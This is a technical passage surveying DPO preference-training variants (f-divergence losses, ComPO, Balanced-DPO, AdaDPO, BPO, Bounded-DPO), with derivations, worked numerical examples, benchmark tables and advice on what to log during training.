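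The older repairs preserved benchmark scores better than DPO in five of six cases, but their win rates were always lower. Llama trained with the SFT loss did far worse than before training. Its implicit reward ranked only 38% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, probably because imitating the preferred responses had outweighed learning to distinguish them from the rejected ones. Many UltraFeedback responses also come from weaker models, which makes them poor examples for Llama 3.1 to imitate. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the preferred responses were mostly the model's own refusals, and the SFT loss did not cause this damage. Adding the SFT loss is sensible when the preferred responses are good enough for SFT.

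### Changing the divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, go back to the objective from which DPO comes and replace its KL penalty. KL belongs to a family of measures called f-divergences, which have the form

$$D_f=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(t_y),\qquad t_y=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

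For KL, $f(t) = t\log t$. Repeating the derivation of DPO with another $f$ gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w)-\beta f'(t_l)\big)$$

With KL, $f'(t)$ is $\log t + 1$, and the ones cancel, leaving ordinary DPO. Pipano and colleagues show that a smooth $f$ doesn't have to be convex, although earlier work assumed it did. It is enough that $f'(t)$ goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, which ensures that the best policy gives every response a nonzero probability.

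Their condition for resisting displacement rests on a second result. The same loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes only to the responses in the data and leaves all others free. The best policy for that objective shifts probability to the best response outside the data until a further shift gains nothing. If that response has reward $r_{\mathrm{out}}$, every response in the data satisfies

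$$f'(t)=\frac{r-r_{\mathrm{out}}}{\beta}$$

The data has only two responses per prompt, so some other response is almost certainly at least as good as the preferred one. The right-hand side is then zero or negative, which puts $t$ at or below the minimum of $f$. For $t\log t$ the minimum is at $1/e$, so the preferred response falls to 37% of its reference probability or less. In the worked pair, it would fall from 0.05 to at most 0.018. To avoid this, $f$ must have its minimum at 1 or above.

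The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since the preferred response can still lose probability when the minimum is at exactly 1. DPO's loss is compatible with displacement but doesn't make it inevitable, because an objective that penalises changes to all responses gives the same loss.

SquaredPO, the loss Pipano and colleagues tested, uses $f(t)=(\log t)^2/2$, which has its minimum at 1 and is not convex. It replaces each log-ratio $\log t$ with $(\log t)/t$. They interpret this as a $\beta$ that grows when a response loses probability, which restrains further drops. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the preferred response unchanged, the margin reaches 2.2 once the rejected response falls to about a tenth of its reference probability, a far smaller shift than DPO needs. SquaredPO therefore probably helps mainly because pairs stop influencing training sooner. In the worked pair at 0.01 and 0.001,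 its loss is practically zero, so it wouldn't restore the probability the preferred response had already lost.

The experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the starting model's. χPO is an earlier method that uses a second penalty alongside the KL penalty.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
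| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

Among preferred responses that lost probability in DPO's first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, the figure was 4.21%. The probability of preferred responses still fell on average with SquaredPO, but much less than with DPO.

SquaredPO avoided the damage from long training, but it barely improved on the starting model. DPO did slightly better after one epoch, though the difference was within the margin of error. Pipano and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.01, at the low end of DPO's usual range. A larger value, or stopping after one epoch, might also have prevented the damage to DPO.

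### Using risky pairs only to compare policies

Filtering removes risky pairs, and MixDPO trains on the preferred side of pairs with small rating gaps. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, use risky pairs to test random changes to the model instead. Their method, ComPO, first sets aside every pair whose two log-probabilities under the reference model differ by 3 or less. After ordinary DPO on the other pairs, it repeats these steps on batches of the pairs it set aside:

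1. Make 1,600 or more small random changes to the weights of the model's output layer, each starting from the current weights.
2. Mark a change as successful if it raises the average log-probability of the preferred responses and lowers that of the rejected ones.
3. Add up the successful changes, subtract the unsuccessful ones, rescale the result and drop its smallest entries.
4. If more than 20% of the changes succeeded, move the weights in that direction. Otherwise leave them alone.

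A change that lowers both responses counts as a failure, however much it widens the margin. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was higher than with DPO on all pairs for each of four models:

| Model | DPO, all pairs | DPO, without the risky pairs | With ComPO added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 9.7 | 9.4 | 11.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.1 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
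| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.6 | 32.9 | 35.8 |

These are single runs, and the gains did not carry over to Arena-Hard, where three scores barely changed and Mistral-7B-Instruct's fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. Removing the risky pairs made little difference by itself. This suggests that the rule for finding them is crude, since two unrelated responses can easily have similar log-probabilities.

The evidence about displacement is also limited. In one test of ComPO on a single pair with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the preferred response's log-probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728 and the rejected response's fell from −47.410 to −47.520. Both changes are in the right direction, but they are small compared with those from DPO, which often shifts log-probabilities by tens of points. ComPO may avoid displacement partly because it hardly changes the model. The runs used 30 GPUs for 100 iterations.

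ComPO's convergence proof assumes a hidden objective that improves exactly when a change passes the test in step 2, but for most models no such objective exists. If policy C passes the test when compared with policy A, C must have a higher value than A. A third policy, B, may give both responses more probability than either A or C does. Moving between A and B then fails the test in both directions, so A and B must have the same value. The same is true of B and C. A and C must therefore have the same value, which contradicts C having a higher value than A.

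### Why outputs can improve anyway

DPO usually makes models better at following instructions even while the preferred responses become less likely, and there are several plausible explanations for this. Razin and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the drop in likelihood, called displacement, is often harmless in instruction-following training and doesn't need to be fixed.

A few tokens may account for most of the fall. When Im and colleagues examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, most tokens' log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. If one token's log-probability falls by 10 in a 300-token response and each of the others rises by 0.02, the response's log-probability falls by about 4, although nearly every token has become more likely. But the position of the unlikely token matters, because if it is the first word of a refusal,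 the model may never generate the rest.

A fall in the preferred response's probability may also be desirable. In Geng and colleagues' experiment with headings, the trained model used so many headings that responses like the preferred ones must have become very rare. In ordinary uses of delta learning, the model should end up better than both responses, so keeping the preferred response's probability from falling would defeat the purpose.

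*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's upward push on preferred responses from its downward push on rejected ones, and finds that the downward push influences behaviour outside the training distribution late in training. The paper suggests that this may help DPO generalise better than SFT, so a fix that weakens the downward push could lose some of that advantage.

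Finally, some fall is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a judge ranks two responses sampled from the reference model. Averaged over many new pairs, the log-ratio of all responses equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. The preferred responses lie half the average gap $\Delta$ above this, so their average log-ratio is

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

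If the average gap is 30 and the divergence is 20, the preferred responses lose 5 and the rejected ones lose 35. Preferred responses lose probability whenever the divergence exceeds half the gap, regardless of how good the new policy's answers are.

### What to log during training

Since a fall can be harmless or dangerous, the developer needs both the probabilities and the model's actual output. Four records cover most of it:

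- The average log-probability of the preferred responses, on training pairs and on held-out ones. Separate averages for refusals, mathematics and general conversation are useful because a fall in a small category can disappear in the overall figure.
- The same averages for the rejected responses. If both sides fall together, the policy is moving probability to responses outside the data.
- The margin, or the gap and $\beta$ separately. A growing margin shows that the policy is learning to separate the pairs, but it looks the same with or without displacement.
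- Samples from the policy on a fixed set of prompts, with scores for correctness, refusals or whatever the training is meant to improve. Only these show where the probability went.

The prompts should include some for which few responses are acceptable. A general instruction-following benchmark could easily fail to show a collapse in refusals, so the set needs unsafe prompts when the training is for safety. Sampling should also start early, since about a dozen updates were enough to more than halve Llama's refusal rate.

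If the preferred responses lose probability while the samples improve, there is little reason to intervene. If the samples get worse, a good first step is to read the samples that changed most and the pairs with the highest length-normalised CHES scores. Pairs with two refusals or two nearly equivalent answers are candidates for removal. If the pairs look sound, a lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint is easier to try first than a new loss.

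## Balancing the updates on preferred and rejected responses

DPO often lowers the probability of the rejected response much more than it raises that of the preferred one. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a run in which the preferred response's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected response's fell throughout. Some researchers attribute this to gradient imbalance, meaning that the DPO loss itself pushes harder on the rejected response. Their fixes give the preferred response more weight or limit the effect of the rejected one. Gradient imbalance concerns how fast the two probabilities change relative to each other, so it is distinct from likelihood displacement, although the same fixes can affect both.

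### Where the factor of five comes from

Write $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the policy's probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and $u$ for the margin. Differentiating the DPO loss with respect to each probability gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P_w}=-\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-u)}{P_w},\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P_l}=\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-u)}{P_l}$$

In the worked pair, the preferred response has probability 0.10, the rejected one has probability 0.02, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The derivatives of the loss with respect to these probabilities are −0.46 and 2.30, so the derivative for the rejected response is five times as large in magnitude. The ratio grows as the policy learns the preference. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) concludes from this kind of analysis that DPO reduces the probability of rejected responses faster than it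 increases that of preferred ones. The paper's argument is purely theoretical and leaves experiments for later work.

The derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities, however, both have size $\beta\sigma(-u)$, or 0.046 here. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *AdaDPO*, although their method is meant to remove the imbalance. The dispute is therefore about which of the two comparisons matters for training.

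### Whether the imbalance is a defect

A training step changes the probabilities only through the model's parameters. Since $\nabla_\theta P = P\,\nabla_\theta \log P$, the parameter update multiplies each derivative above by the response's probability. The factors of $P_w$ and $P_l$ cancel, which leaves the equal coefficients in DPO's gradient, so the rejected response's larger derivative doesn't give it a larger share of the update.

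The actual changes in probability can even go the other way, as in Morimura and colleagues' calculation, where the more probable response changes more.

Treating each response as one output of a softmax gives a similar result. Suppose the two logits can move independently, and a DPO step raises the preferred response's logit by a small amount $\delta$ and lowers the rejected one's by $\delta$. The preferred response's probability then rises by $0.10 \times 0.92\,\delta = 0.092\,\delta$, and the rejected response's falls by $0.02 \times 1.08\,\delta = 0.0216\,\delta$. All other responses together lose the remaining $0.0704\,\delta$. In a real network the logits don't move independently, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* points out that policies can make the same progress on the preference objective while redistributing probability in very different ways.

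The best argument that the imbalance is a defect comes from reinforcement learning. An algorithm that samples from the policy draws a response with probability 0.10 five times as often as one with probability 0.02, so its average update gives the first response five times the weight. A loss with equal derivatives with respect to each response's probability reproduces this weighting on a fixed data set.

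Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, simulated the difference with 100 possible responses arranged along a line, with the model's most likely response and the annotators' favourite at different points. When the data covered all responses evenly, DPO's strongest updates could fall far from both points, while those of a balanced loss stayed closer to what the model was likely to produce. When the data came from the model's own distribution, the two kinds of loss behaved similarly. If the simulation is a good guide, the imbalance matters mainly for off-policy data.

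A serious drawback of weighting by probability is that it does least for good responses that the model rarely gives, which are often the ones a developer most wants to teach. If the right answer has a probability of 0.001 and the wrong one 0.10, a loss balanced this way pushes the wrong answer's log-probability down 100 times as hard as it pushes the right answer's up.

Two other arguments for treating preferred and rejected responses differently don't depend on how one measures the gradient. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *BPO* that lowering a response's probability is easier, since raising the probability of any alternative tokens will do it, while raising a particular response's probability requires the model to learn what makes that response right. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that DPO can minimise its loss by driving the rejected response's probability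 to zero, whatever happens to the preferred one. Raising the preferred response's probability can add only a limited amount to the margin, because a probability can't exceed 1. In the worked pair, raising it from 0.05 adds at most 0.30 to the margin at $\beta = 0.1$.

The ceiling matters less for long responses. A 200-token answer with a log-probability of −139 could gain up to 139, but a gap of 22 is enough to cut the pair's weight to 0.1. Sun and colleagues' argument is more general, but they don't measure the difference in difficulty directly.

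### Balanced-DPO

Ma and colleagues first tried the smallest possible change. It multiplies the gradient on the preferred response by

$$\lambda = 1+\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\log\frac{P_w}{P_l},\;\Delta_{\min},\;\Delta_{\max}\right)$$

and leaves the value of the loss as it was. Full balance would need a multiplier proportional to $P_w/P_l$ itself, but they found that this often made the gradient too large for stable training. The clipped logarithm is a compromise. In the worked pair, $\log 5$ is 1.61, so with $\Delta_{\max} = 0.5$ the multiplier is 1.5.

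The asymmetric version sets $\Delta_{\min}$ to zero, so the multiplier never falls below 1. The symmetric version also reduces the update on the preferred response when it is less likely than the rejected one, with a minimum multiplier of $1/1.5$, or about 0.67. A second pair of versions multiplies the preferred log-ratio in the loss itself by $\lambda$.

Their final method, Balanced-DPO, weights both log-ratios. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the log-ratios, the loss is

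$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\lambda_w r_w-\beta(1-\lambda_w)r_l\big),\qquad \lambda_w=\frac{\log P_l}{\log P_w+\log P_l}$$

In the worked pair, the logarithms are −2.30 for the preferred response and −3.91 for the rejected one, so the weights are 0.63 and 0.37 respectively. If we treat the weights as constants, the derivative with respect to probability on the rejected side falls from five times that on the preferred side to 2.9 times.

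The method has two side effects. Because the weights sum to 1, the loss is plain DPO with half the $\beta$ when the two responses are equally likely. $\lambda_w$ also depends heavily on length, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. In the earlier example of a 200-token preferred response and a 50-token rejected one, the total log-probabilities were −100 and −40. The preferred response then gets a weight of 0.29 and the rejected one 0.71, which is the opposite of the method's intended effect.

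The toy test had 20 prompts with 20 possible responses each. The best response to each prompt had the same number as the prompt, and the researchers hid a share of the prompt-response combinations from training. The table gives the average reward:

| Loss | Nothing hidden | 20% hidden | 40% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.28 | 3.98 | 4.71 |
| First version, asymmetric | 4.56 | 4.46 | 5.02 |
| First version, symmetric | 5.40 | 5.30 | 6.15 |
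| Second version, asymmetric | 3.79 | 4.05 | 4.04 |
| Second version, symmetric | 4.45 | 4.24 | 4.82 |
| Balanced-DPO | 4.45 | 4.40 | 4.68 |

The first symmetric version won by a wide margin, while Balanced-DPO scored close to plain DPO. Hiding more combinations did not consistently lower the reward, so the test provides little evidence that unseen responses cause trouble. Ma and colleagues' theory also conflicts with their introduction, where they say gradient imbalance makes DPO give too much probability to responses outside the data. They later prove that, under their assumptions, DPO does this less than a balanced loss does.

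The order changed on real data. Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on SafeRLHF, a data set with separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. They scored the model's answers with a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm.

| Loss | Helpfulness | Harm | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.69 | −1.94 | 68.2% |
| First version, asymmetric | −0.21 | −2.55 | 77.7% |
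| First version, symmetric | −0.81 | −1.82 | 67.6% |
| Balanced-DPO | 0.78 | −4.13 | 86.2% |

The symmetric version's validation loss sometimes jumped during training. It recovered quickly on the toy problem but not on real data. Clipping may contribute to these jumps. The log-probabilities of two long responses usually differ by far more than the limit of 0.3 used here, so the multiplier is nearly always at its maximum or minimum and can flip between them when the more likely response changes.

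On Anthropic HH, Balanced-DPO raised the safety rate from 78.3% to 81.9%. Helpfulness barely changed, from 1.38 to 1.45.

An 18-point gain in safety is large, but factors other than balance could explain it. The tables contain only one DPO run on each data set, so they don't show what halving $\beta$ alone would have done. Length could also explain the gain if the safe responses in these data tend to be short refusals, because Balanced-DPO gives short responses extra weight. The scores also come only from reward and cost models, and the experiments cover one base model.

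### AdaDPO

Chen and colleagues aim for exact balance. They keep $\beta$ on the rejected side and multiply it on the preferred side by how far the policy has shifted towards the preferred response:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta_w r_w-\beta r_l),\qquad \beta_w=\beta\cdot\mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{P_w/R_w}{P_l/R_l}\right)$$

$R_w$ and $R_l$ are the reference model's probabilities. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the ratio as a constant during backpropagation. Without it, the gradient would also flow through the ratio and upset the balance. A version that uses $P_w/P_l$, without the reference model, gave nearly identical results.

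In the worked pair the ratio is 5, so without a cap $\beta_w$ would be 0.5 and the two derivatives in probability would be equal. But large ratios make training unstable, so Chen and colleagues cap the ratio at 2. With the cap, $\beta_w$ is 0.2 and the rejected side's derivative is still 2.5 times as large. In their discussion they say the cap applies to $\beta_w$, but in their account of the implementation they apply it to the ratio. The second reading fits the results better. At $\beta = 0.01$, a cap of 2 on $\beta_w$ would take effect only when the ratio reached 200, yet changing the cap made a clear difference at that setting.

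The main experiments also replace the log-ratios inside the ratio with per-token averages, because totals over long responses would hit the cap almost immediately. In the example with 200 and 50 tokens, the log-ratios are 4 and −1. Using averages instead of totals reduces the ratio from $e^5$, or 148, to $e^{0.04}$, or 1.04, which makes the loss almost the same as plain DPO.

The tested method therefore departs from DPO mainly when $\beta$ is small. For two 200-token answers, an ordinary DPO margin of 2.2 requires a gap of 22 at $\beta = 0.1$, or a ratio of about 1.12. At $\beta = 0.01$, the gap is 220 and the ratio is about 3, so the cap applies.

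The multiplier also works against DPO's weighting, which reduces a pair's influence once the policy has learned it. AdaDPO increases the push on the preferred response as the ratio grows. If the policy has shifted toward the rejected response, the ratio is below 1 and the preferred response gets a weaker push than the rejected one.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with four learning rates and four values of $\beta$ for each method. The table gives each method's best results:

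| | Starting model | DPO | AdaDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 28.5 | 46.4 | 48.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 28.8 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 26.3 | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| MT-Bench | 7.58 | 8.01 | 8.03 |

The 1.9-point lead in length-controlled win rate is about the size of each score's reported standard deviation, 1.8. The full set of runs is better evidence, with AdaDPO ahead on length-controlled win rate in 13 of the 16 settings. Its raw win rate was higher in only nine, close to the eight expected by chance, and its answers were shorter in 12, so the gain seems to come more from length than from how often the judge preferred the answers. The confidence intervals on Arena-Hard overlap, and the MT-Bench difference is too small to matter. All the runs use one model and one data set, and *AdaDPO* calls its experiments preliminary in the abstract on the ICML conference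 website.

A higher cap lets the loss come closer to full balance, but at $\beta = 0.01$, raising the cap from 2 to 4 to 10 lowered the length-controlled win rate from 44.2% to 39.8% to 34.9%. If imbalance were the main fault, raising the cap should have helped. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to unstable training at high caps. Ma and colleagues also had to settle for less than full balance, so a modest extra weight on the preferred response may help for reasons unrelated to the equality that both papers derive.

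AdaDPO also complicates monitoring. Chen and colleagues note that its loss and margin aren't comparable with DPO's because both include the changing multiplier. The scaling can also change reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, unless both sides have the same multiplier, though Chen and colleagues treat this metric as unaffected. For example, log-ratios of −10 for the preferred response and −12 for the rejected one give a positive margin, but multiplying only the preferred side by 1.3 lowers it to −13 and makes the margin negative. Computing the ordinary DPO margin for both models would give a fair comparison.

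The same multiplier could in principle go into IPO, R-DPO, SimPO and ORPO. Chen and colleagues give formulas for all four but haven't tested them.

### BPO: training the weaker side

Balanced Preference Optimization (BPO), from Sun and colleagues, replaces the difference between the two log-ratios with whichever side has made less progress:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\min(r_w,\,-\alpha r_l)\big)$$

Each update affects only one response. If $r_w$ is smaller than $-\alpha r_l$, the gradient raises the probability of the preferred response. Otherwise, it lowers the probability of the rejected one.

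With $\alpha = 1$ and the worked pair at probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, the preferred response has gained 0.693 in log-probability and the rejected one has lost 0.916. The gain is smaller, so the next step raises the probability of the preferred response. If the probabilities fall to 0.01 and 0.001, the smaller quantity becomes −1.609 and the BPO loss rises from 0.659 to 0.777. DPO instead gives a lower loss at 0.01 and 0.001, even though both responses have lost most of their probability.

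A smaller $\alpha$ shrinks each update on the rejected response, which Sun and colleagues describe as relaxing the pressure on it, but it also means that response must fall further before the two sides balance. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the rejected response must lose 3.3 times as much log-probability as the preferred one gains before the loss trains the preferred one. In the worked pair, this setting would train only the rejected response. The best values in their experiments were 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the loss function, so the best results came from allowing the rejected response to fall considerably further than the preferred one rose.

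They also prove that if the quantity inside $\sigma$ is at least $\gamma$, the preferred response is at least $e^{\gamma/\beta}$ times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model, which follows directly from taking a minimum. The proof doesn't show that training will reach a positive $\gamma$ on every pair, but in their runs with $\alpha = 1$, the average implicit reward of the preferred responses stayed positive and kept rising, while it declined under the losses without the minimum.

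The tests used mathematics problems. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem, and a correct solution formed a pair with an incorrect one. These are the average accuracies on five competition-level benchmarks:

| Model | DPO | BPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.2 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 42.8 | 48.8 |

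The gain over DPO for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is 5.7 points. The abstract gives a larger improvement, from 35.0% to 46.7%, because it compares against the model before any preference training.

Part of that gain comes from a different loss function. The 46.7% matches the result with a hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-z)$, where $z$ is the quantity that DPO would put inside $\sigma$. With DPO's logistic loss and $\alpha = 0.3$, the minimum raised accuracy from 41.0% to 44.5%, compared with 44.4% for a model trained only with SFT and 44.9% for DPO-Positive. With four other loss functions, the minimum added between 0.4 and 1.9 points.

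Small benchmarks also strongly affect the average. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems but makes up a fifth of it. On the 7B model, AIME accuracy was 6.7% (two problems) with DPO and 30.0% (nine problems) with BPO, which accounts for 4.7 points of BPO's 5.7-point average gain over DPO. On Minerva Math, BPO scored 8.1 points lower than DPO. The DPO baseline may have been poorly tuned, since DPO training lowered the AIME score from 23.3% to 6.7% and its learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ was high for DPO.

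BPO's main drawback is that a clear preference for the better response is no longer enough to make the loss small. Suppose training has raised the preferred response's log-probability by 50 and left the rejected one unchanged. DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ would give this pair a weight of 0.007. BPO keeps the factor $\sigma$ at 0.5 and pushes the rejected response down, even if it was a decent answer that narrowly lost. The method makes more sense when one response is correct and the other is wrong, as in these tests.

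Sun and colleagues estimate that updating on only one response per pair halves the computation. The model still needs a forward pass on both responses to find the smaller side, so this saves at most one backward pass per pair.

### Bounded-DPO: capping the rejected side

Cho and colleagues leave the preferred side alone and limit how much the rejected side can contribute. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's:

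$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta r_w-\beta\log\frac{P_{\mathrm{mix}}}{R_l}\right),\qquad P_{\mathrm{mix}}=\lambda P_l+(1-\lambda)R_l$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is plain DPO. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability, so the rejected side can add at most $\beta\log 2$ to the margin, or 0.069 at $\beta = 0.1$. In the worked pair, the mixture is 0.035, so the gradient on the rejected response's log-probability is $\lambda P_l/P_{\mathrm{mix}} = 0.29$ times as large as the gradient on the preferred one's. The method needs no extra passes through the model, because DPO already requires the reference probabilities.

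The cap also protects the preferred response. Training starts with a margin of zero. If the loss on a pair never rises, the margin never becomes negative, so

$$\frac{P_w}{R_w}\;\ge\;\frac{P_{\mathrm{mix}}}{R_l}\;\ge\;1-\lambda$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the preferred response keeps at least half of its reference probability. This limit is strict for a long response, because DPO often lowers log-probabilities by tens of nats and the bound allows a drop of only 0.69. But the proof covers only a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some of them rises, so the bound is not guaranteed for every pair.

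Bounded-DPO does little to suppress rejected responses. Once a rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 5, the push on it is below 1% of the push on the preferred one. For a 200-token response, this happens when each token is only about 2.5% less likely, so the policy could still write something very similar. From then on, training is close to SFT on the preferred response, with a weight that shrinks as the preferred response's log-ratio grows. Bounded-DPO could therefore be a poor choice for making a model stop giving a particular kind of harmful answer.

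Bounded-DPO also changes the optimum. With one preference pair, the loss reaches its minimum only when the policy always gives the preferred response, so keeping the policy near the reference model depends on limiting training.

To see how training changes the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses, Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO lowered both log-probabilities. Bounded-DPO raised the preferred response's and lowered the rejected response's, and the policy stayed close to the reference model. Adding an SFT loss to DPO also moved them in these directions but took the policy much further from the reference model.

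The main tests used UltraFeedback for IFEval. For GSM8K, they used UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems. The IFEval figure is the average of four accuracy measures.

| Training | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO plus SFT loss | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

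Bounded-DPO had the best score in each column, and it beat DPO at every $\lambda$ tested. The differences are small, and each configuration had only one run. On the strictest IFEval measure, the smaller model's gain over DPO is 14 of 541 prompts. Neither benchmark tests whether the model has stopped producing bad responses, which is where the cap would be most likely to do harm.

### The same pair under each loss

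The table applies each loss to the worked pair with $\beta = 0.1$. Each response is a single token, so AdaDPO's per-token averages have no effect. Within a row, the loss favours whichever of the last two columns has the lower value. Values in different rows are not comparable.

| Loss | Push on the log-probabilities, preferred to rejected | Rejected side's derivative in probability, relative to the preferred side's | Loss at 0.10 and 0.02 | Loss at 0.01 and 0.001 |
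|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 to 1 | 5 | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Balanced-DPO | 1 to 0.59 | 2.9 | 0.655 | 0.664 |
| AdaDPO, cap of 2 | 1 to 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.585 | 0.659 |
| BPO, α = 1 | 1 to 0 | 0 | 0.659 | 0.777 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 1 to 0.29 | 1.4 | 0.642 | 0.741 |

All four repairs favour a coefficient of 0.10 on the preferred response and 0.02 on the rejected one. In standard DPO, an equal fall in both log-ratios leaves the loss unchanged. With a larger coefficient on the preferred side, the same fall increases the loss. This penalty may explain more of the benefit than balancing the updates does.

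The effect can reverse with Balanced-DPO and AdaDPO. When the preferred response is much longer, Balanced-DPO gives the rejected response the larger coefficient, so lowering the probabilities of both responses together reduces the loss. The same happens in AdaDPO when the ratio is below 1. Developers using either method should check how many pairs give the preferred response the smaller weight.

Unequal coefficients also break the link to DPO's underlying objective, because $\beta\log Z(x)$ no longer cancels. With coefficients of 0.2 for the preferred response and 0.1 for the rejected one, half of the preferred response's term remains, and the loss no longer estimates the Bradley-Terry preference probability. The resulting policy may still be good, but DPO's guarantee about the optimum no longer applies. Pointwise losses also depend on the level of each response, and they did worse than pairwise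 losses in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests with an 8-billion-parameter model.

As with an added SFT loss, extra weight on the preferred response makes sense only when that response is good enough to imitate.

A simple control would show whether the adaptive formulas are necessary. It would multiply the preferred log-ratio by a constant, such as 1.5, so that the extra weight doesn't depend on the policy's probabilities. The main comparisons for these four methods don't include this control. If a constant did as well as AdaDPO or Balanced-DPO under the same tuning, the gain would come from favouring the preferred response rather than from adapting the weight, and a developer could use the simpler loss.

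## Assigning credit to individual tokens

A larger weight on one response still applies equally to all of its tokens, because the response's log-ratio is a sum over tokens. A wrong word therefore gets the same weight as the harmless words around it.

Suppose the worked pair consists of two three-token answers to a question about the capital of Australia, with these log-ratios:

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Sum |
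|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred: "It's Canberra." | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rejected: "That's Sydney." | −0.02 | −0.85 | −0.05 | −0.92 |

The gap is 1.61, as before, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the pair's gradient weight is 0.460. DPO pushes down "Sydney" and the full stop after it with the same coefficient, 0.046.

Several variants multiply each token's log-ratio by its own weight, $c_t$ in the general loss. With weights of 0.5, 2 and 0.5 in both responses, the gap grows to 2.98 and the pair's gradient weight falls to 0.426. The coefficient becomes 0.085 for the city names and 0.021 for the other tokens. The loss falls from 0.616 to 0.555 even though the policy hasn't changed, so a lower loss under a weighted method doesn't show that the policy is better.

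The arithmetic is easy. The difficulty is finding out which tokens deserve the larger weights, since the preference label covers only the whole response.

### The log-ratio as a per-token reward

DPO may already supply per-token scores. Treat each token as a separate decision with its own reward $r_t$, and let $s_t$ be the prompt plus all the tokens before token $t$. Let $V(s_t)$ be the highest expected sum of the rewards still to come, minus the KL penalty on the remaining tokens. Applying DPO's derivation to one token at a time, with the value of the future added to the reward, gives

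$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

When summed over a whole response, the $V$ terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $V(x)$, the value at the start. Both responses share $V(x)$, so it drops out of the margin and leaves the ordinary DPO loss. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) derives the loss this way, and *From r to Q* (2024) interprets the log-ratio the same way. A token has a large log-ratio when it changes what the rest of the response can achieve. For example, writing "Sydney" rules out a good answer, while the full stop changes little.

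This describes the optimal policy. In training, the label constrains only the sum over tokens, so the loss on this example would be the same if the −0.85 were on the full stop instead. The model can learn which token deserves the credit only from other pairs. Full stops appear on both sides of most pairs, so the updates on them roughly cancel. Wrong city names appear mostly in rejected responses, so the updates on them don't. *TokenRatio* (2026) argues that this way of assigning credit is too indirect, particularly in long responses. It builds its loss on a token-level preference model instead, but still needs only whole-response labels.

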